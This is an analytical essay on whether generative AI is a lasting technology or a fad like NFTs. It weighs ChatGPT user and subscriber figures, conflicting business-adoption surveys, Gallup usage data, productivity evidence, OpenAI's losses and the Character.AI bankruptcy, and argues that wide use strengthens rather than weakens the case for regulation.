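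Bitcoin has lasted since 2009 even though most demand for it depends on hopes about its price. It has attracted new buyers after each crash, and gold has attracted buyers on similar terms for much longer. Demand that depends on price is therefore unstable, but it won't necessarily end.

People overestimated the internet as well as blockchain, so inaccurate forecasts do not distinguish technologies that spread widely from those that didn't. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 79% of respondents expected nine-tenths of the world's people to have regular internet access by 2025, but only about three-quarters were online that year. Regulation doesn't distinguish them either. Railways flourished under close supervision by Parliament, while NFTs and the metaverse shrank with hardly any rules aimed at them.

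### Choosing the comparison

Critics of AI choose examples of failure and supporters choose examples of success, but a single technology can provide both. Among internet companies, Pets.com failed and Amazon succeeded, though Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001. The Australian Securities Exchange cancelled its blockchain project, but blockchain is also used for $300 billion of stablecoins.

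Gerard complains that people compare Bitcoin with the internet only to excuse Bitcoin's failure in the wider market. He is right that the comparison ignores how many people were already using the internet for everyday purposes when internet companies' shares crashed. But his claim that blockchain has nothing to show for ten years of hype is fair for most business blockchains, though not for stablecoins.

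The three tests in the table also have a weakness, because they come from cases whose outcomes are known. They are more convincing if observers could have applied them at the time. Liverpool's passengers were buying tickets more than a decade before the mania, and half of American adults were online when technology shares crashed. Observers could also have seen Gartner's 1% figure for blockchain in 2018 and that Horizon Worlds was nearly empty in 2022.

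In October 2020, many observers would have wrongly expected TradeLens to succeed. It had data on nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo, two of Maersk's biggest rivals were partners, and its use was growing. But the shippers and forwarders who were supposed to pay for it saw little reason to, a warning sign that the container figures couldn't show.

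## How generative AI compares

Generative AI's figures are far larger than TradeLens's ever were, but a forecaster should still check, as with TradeLens, whether people come back, pay, and get something they couldn't easily get before.

### Users and subscribers

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Both figures come from OpenAI, and the first counts weekly users rather than total sign-ups.

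Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and sells AI itself, estimates a broader figure, the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product, by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 17.8% worldwide, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported 18.8% for the second quarter, or about a billion of the roughly 5.3 billion people of working age. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has little data from Russia, Iran and parts of China, and a single use in the period is enough to count. Still, two different methods give around a billion users, so the true number is unlikely to be several times smaller.

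ChatGPT's growth has slowed. Its weekly users quadrupled from 200 million to 800 million between August 2024 and October 2025, then grew by half over the next fourteen months. Moon (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there seven months late, and attributed the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. Users who switch to a rival's chatbot are still using generative AI.

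The number of subscribers has risen roughly 70% in nine months, from about 59 million in February 2026 to 100 million now. It seems to have doubled because OpenAI reported more than 50 million in February, but Faisal points out that this figure left out business plans, which had more than 9 million users according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site.

OpenAI has also reported that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work (TechWeb, 2026). This would be excellent evidence of lasting adoption if the figures covered everyone who signed up. If they cover only those who stayed, the departure of light users could produce the same result. Suppose that 50 people send two messages a day and another 50 send six, an average of four. If all the light users leave, the average rises to six, a 50% increase, although nobody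 is sending more messages.

### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of American businesses and workers are much less consistent. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025 whose results ranged from 18% to 78%. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census Bureau data, give other figures from the same months.

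| Who answered | What counted as use | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services, in the past two weeks | 10% of firms | Goldschlag |
| Firms, November 2025 | AI in any business function, in the past two weeks | 17% of firms | Goldschlag |
| Firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same | 32%, giving each firm weight by its number of employees | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
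| Workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% of workers | Allen |
| Senior executives, November 2025 | Any AI at their firm | 78%, weighted by employees | Allen |

The first three rows come from the same Census Bureau survey. The jump from 10% to 17% happened mainly because the Bureau changed its question. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements answered no in September and could answer yes in November.

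The jump to 32% comes from the arithmetic. Imagine an economy of 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 300 each, for a total of 3,900 workers. Nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, and a third of the staff at those firms use it. Then 17% of firms have adopted AI, 64% of workers are employed at a firm that has, and 21% of workers use it. All three figures are true, and a speaker can pick whichever one suits their argument. The effect is similar in the real economy because firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen.

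The choice of respondents matters as much. In a 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners connected with its own training programme, 76% said their businesses used AI, while the Census Bureau found that fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees did. Nearly nine in ten companies in McKinsey's latest survey regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but more than a third of the companies surveyed have revenues of at least $1 billion. Leach's figure of 78% of American businesses matches an earlier edition of the McKinsey survey, which drew respondents from many countries and did not estimate AI use among American businesses in general.

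A fair account of the trend therefore has to compare only answers to the same Census question. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that under the new one it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% a year later. Joining the two series would suggest that use had grown more than fivefold, but nobody knows how much of the jump from 10% to 17.3% was real.

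The old survey question misled sceptics. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to estimate, weighting firms by size, that 11% of American workers were using AI at work, down one percentage point, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Large firms had reported a sharp fall. The dip, whatever its cause, did not last, and the share of firms using AI rose by almost half in the following year.

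Adoption is also uneven. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of retailers using AI at around 14% in the spring. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

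### How often employees use it

The polling company Gallup asks tens of thousands of American employees how often they use AI in their jobs, which is closer to a measure of habit. The 2025 figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, the February 2026 figures from his *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and the latest from Gallup's tracking page.

| Use of AI at work | Second quarter 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
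|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

"Half of American workers use AI" is true only of the top row, which includes someone who asked a chatbot for help with a speech in March and again in July. The bottom row is more informative because it shows daily use. Daily users rose from a fifth of all users in the second quarter of 2025 to three in ten by August 2026. In a fad, the share of people who keep using the thing after trying it usually shrinks.

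Some of this use may be less voluntary than it looks. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it often. Managers may be helping staff discover something useful, or staff may be using AI because their managers are watching.

Goldschlag compares AI with earlier machines. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of factories' power capacity. The share of employed Americans who used a computer at work rose from about a quarter in 1984 to half in 1997. Generative AI has spread faster, though Gallup's 32% is probably a fairer comparison with computer use at work than its 53%. Generative AI was also easier to adopt, because most office workers already had everything they needed to open ChatGPT, while a factory owner who wanted electric motors often had to rebuild the factory.

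### What people get out of it

Heavy use would be weak evidence if the tool weren't useful, and the best evidence that generative AI is useful comes from software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. His estimate of how long it would once have taken is a guess, but the new program runs.

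Science has similar cases besides the mathematical proofs of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. A model working with one researcher had found the attack, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day and that on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

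However, people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, so the result doesn't show how AI affects programmers' speed now, but it is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people to rate their own productivity. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, calls evidence of workplace gains scarce. He cites the analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. That could mean that AI creates work, or equally that the busiest people were the first to look for help.

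Even real savings would be hard to see in national statistics. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI saves its users up to an hour a day, according to Lichtenberg's earlier *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (2026). If every one of Gallup's daily users saved a full hour out of eight, the total would be

$$0.16 \times \frac{1}{8} = 0.02$$

or 2% of all working hours. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.7% a year, and only if people spent the hour on more work instead of a longer lunch.

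People are more likely to say that AI has improved their productivity than that it has changed their organisation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, in which 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of that profit and called its effect significant. Similarly, Gallup found that 65% of employees whose organisations have introduced AI saw a positive effect on productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

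The flat 37% is the best number a sceptic has. Part of the explanation is cost, since about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that the price of running AI had limited their use of it. Competition may also play a part. Suppose a translation agency charges $110 for a job that costs it $100, and software cuts the cost to $80. If only one agency has the software, its profit per job rises from $10 to $30. If every agency has it, they undercut one another until the price falls to about $90 and profit is back to $10. Customers save $20 a job, but a survey of the agencies' profits would show no effect. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because in most industries AI hasn't yet spread far enough for rivals to compete the gains away. Some companies have probably also bought tools that they don't know how to use.

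### Money and the fate of companies

The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Fortune reported that its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

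Revenue figures, like survey results, depend on definitions. Many outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios (October 2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that someone had adjusted the figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

OpenAI's investors subsidize its users. The quarterly loss comes to about $3 a month for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, which advertising or cheaper computing might cover. For each of the 100 million who pay, it comes to about $36 a month on top of what they pay now, and many would cancel if they had to cover it. These figures are crude, because much of the loss pays for training future models and much of the revenue comes from businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models. But they suggest that if investors' money ran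 out, free use would shrink or get worse long before paid use disappeared.

If OpenAI failed, its customers could move to Google or Anthropic within minutes, and anyone with suitable computers could keep running the models that other developers have released for download. A company's technology and users can move elsewhere without its debts, lawsuits and rent.

Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion. Its founders had left for Google two years earlier, and families had sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the old valuation, subject to a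 court's approval. The service will keep running, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026).

### The comparison with NFTs

Generative AI does well on all three traits shared by most of the technologies that were expected to spread everywhere and lasted. Hundreds of millions of people use it every week. It is clearly better or cheaper than what people had before for programming, drafting and translation, though its advantage for much other work is small or unproven. People also buy ChatGPT subscriptions to use them, rather than to resell them at a higher price.

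NFT buyers mostly did hope for that, which is why trading could fall by 97% in eight months. A fall of that size would take ChatGPT from 1.2 billion weekly users to 36 million, about a third of the number who now pay for it. It is very hard to see what could cause this except a better product replacing ChatGPT, and that product would almost certainly be another AI. The NFT analogy was a reasonable warning in 2022, when there was little evidence beyond publicity, but it is no longer tenable as a forecast that generative AI will collapse.

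The speculation in generative AI is in the investment. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026. If that proves to be too much, share prices could fall, as railway shares did after 1845, while people keep using the product, perhaps at a higher price.

The analogy is still useful as a warning about confident forecasts. A bank forecast an $80 billion NFT market, and people who should know have also misjudged AI. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' forecasts to the Census Bureau with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were nearly right, and the latest were too low by 2.3 percentage points. Executives have been worse at predicting job cuts. In McKinsey's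 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, about double the share who then reported that it had. Sceptics have done no better. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) described OpenAI as having great trouble getting people to pay, about a year and a half before it passed 100 million subscribers.

Particular uses may also fade even though the technology lasts. AI agents are the most likely to, since they have drawn the most excitement lately and few organisations have deployed any. Gartner blames the cancellations it forecasts on cost, unclear value and poor control of risks. These cancellations would produce many headlines about the end of a bubble, but use could still grow. If 60 organisations in every 100 try agents, as the companies in Gartner's survey expect, and 40% of them give up, 36 are left, more than twice today's 17. Those left may be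 mostly large companies. According to McKinsey, the share of large companies using agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at about 22%.

### Wide use and the case for rules

The evidence so far favours the prediction that generative AI will be in wide use for years. It does not give comparable support to the conclusion that rules are therefore useless, because all of this growth happened under existing laws.

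Microsoft estimates that close to 50% of working-age people in France and Ireland used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITHome, compared with 33.0% in the United States. France and Ireland are subject to the EU's AI Act and its privacy law. These figures don't show that strict rules increase adoption, because countries differ in many other ways and Microsoft's method is rough. But European rules have evidently not kept people from using AI, which supports both the claim that it will spread regardless of regulation and the claim that governments can regulate it without preventing its adoption.

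Wide use changes which rules make sense. A ban on chatbots would have affected few people in 2022 but would now take away something hundreds of millions rely on, so the case against a ban is much stronger. Safety rules have become more valuable for the same reason. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, then at ten million conversations a day it gives such advice to ten people a day. At a billion conversations a day, that rises to a thousand people, and it would still be a hundred if the developer had made the chatbot ten times safer.

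Sceptics who want regulation often make the same mistake as people who argue from inevitability, resting their case on the opposite forecast. They reason that generative AI is mostly hype and will fade as NFTs did, so governments can restrict it at no real loss. Every new report of growing use then seems to weaken the case for rules, and if AI really were about to vanish, most rules about it would waste a legislature's time. Leach, for example, wanted stronger regulation and also predicted that the technology would never live up to its promoters' claims. Her case for regulation didn't need the prediction and would have been stronger without it.

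A system can be bad at a particular job and still be popular with the people who buy it, as was the software that wrongly matched Robert Williams's face to a shoplifter's. Poor performance is a reason to restrict the system in that job, whether ten police forces use it or ten thousand. A company's failure can also create a need for law. When Character.AI went bankrupt, it still held its users' private conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). The company has since said that user data will pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

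A professor writing in Prospect had used Google's AI to write a program in about a tenth of the time it would otherwise have taken him, and he was willing to assume that the technology would transform how people work. But he asked how much electricity use, pollution and lost work people should accept in exchange, and complained that investors had jumped from "possible" to "inevitable" without asking whether the result was desirable.
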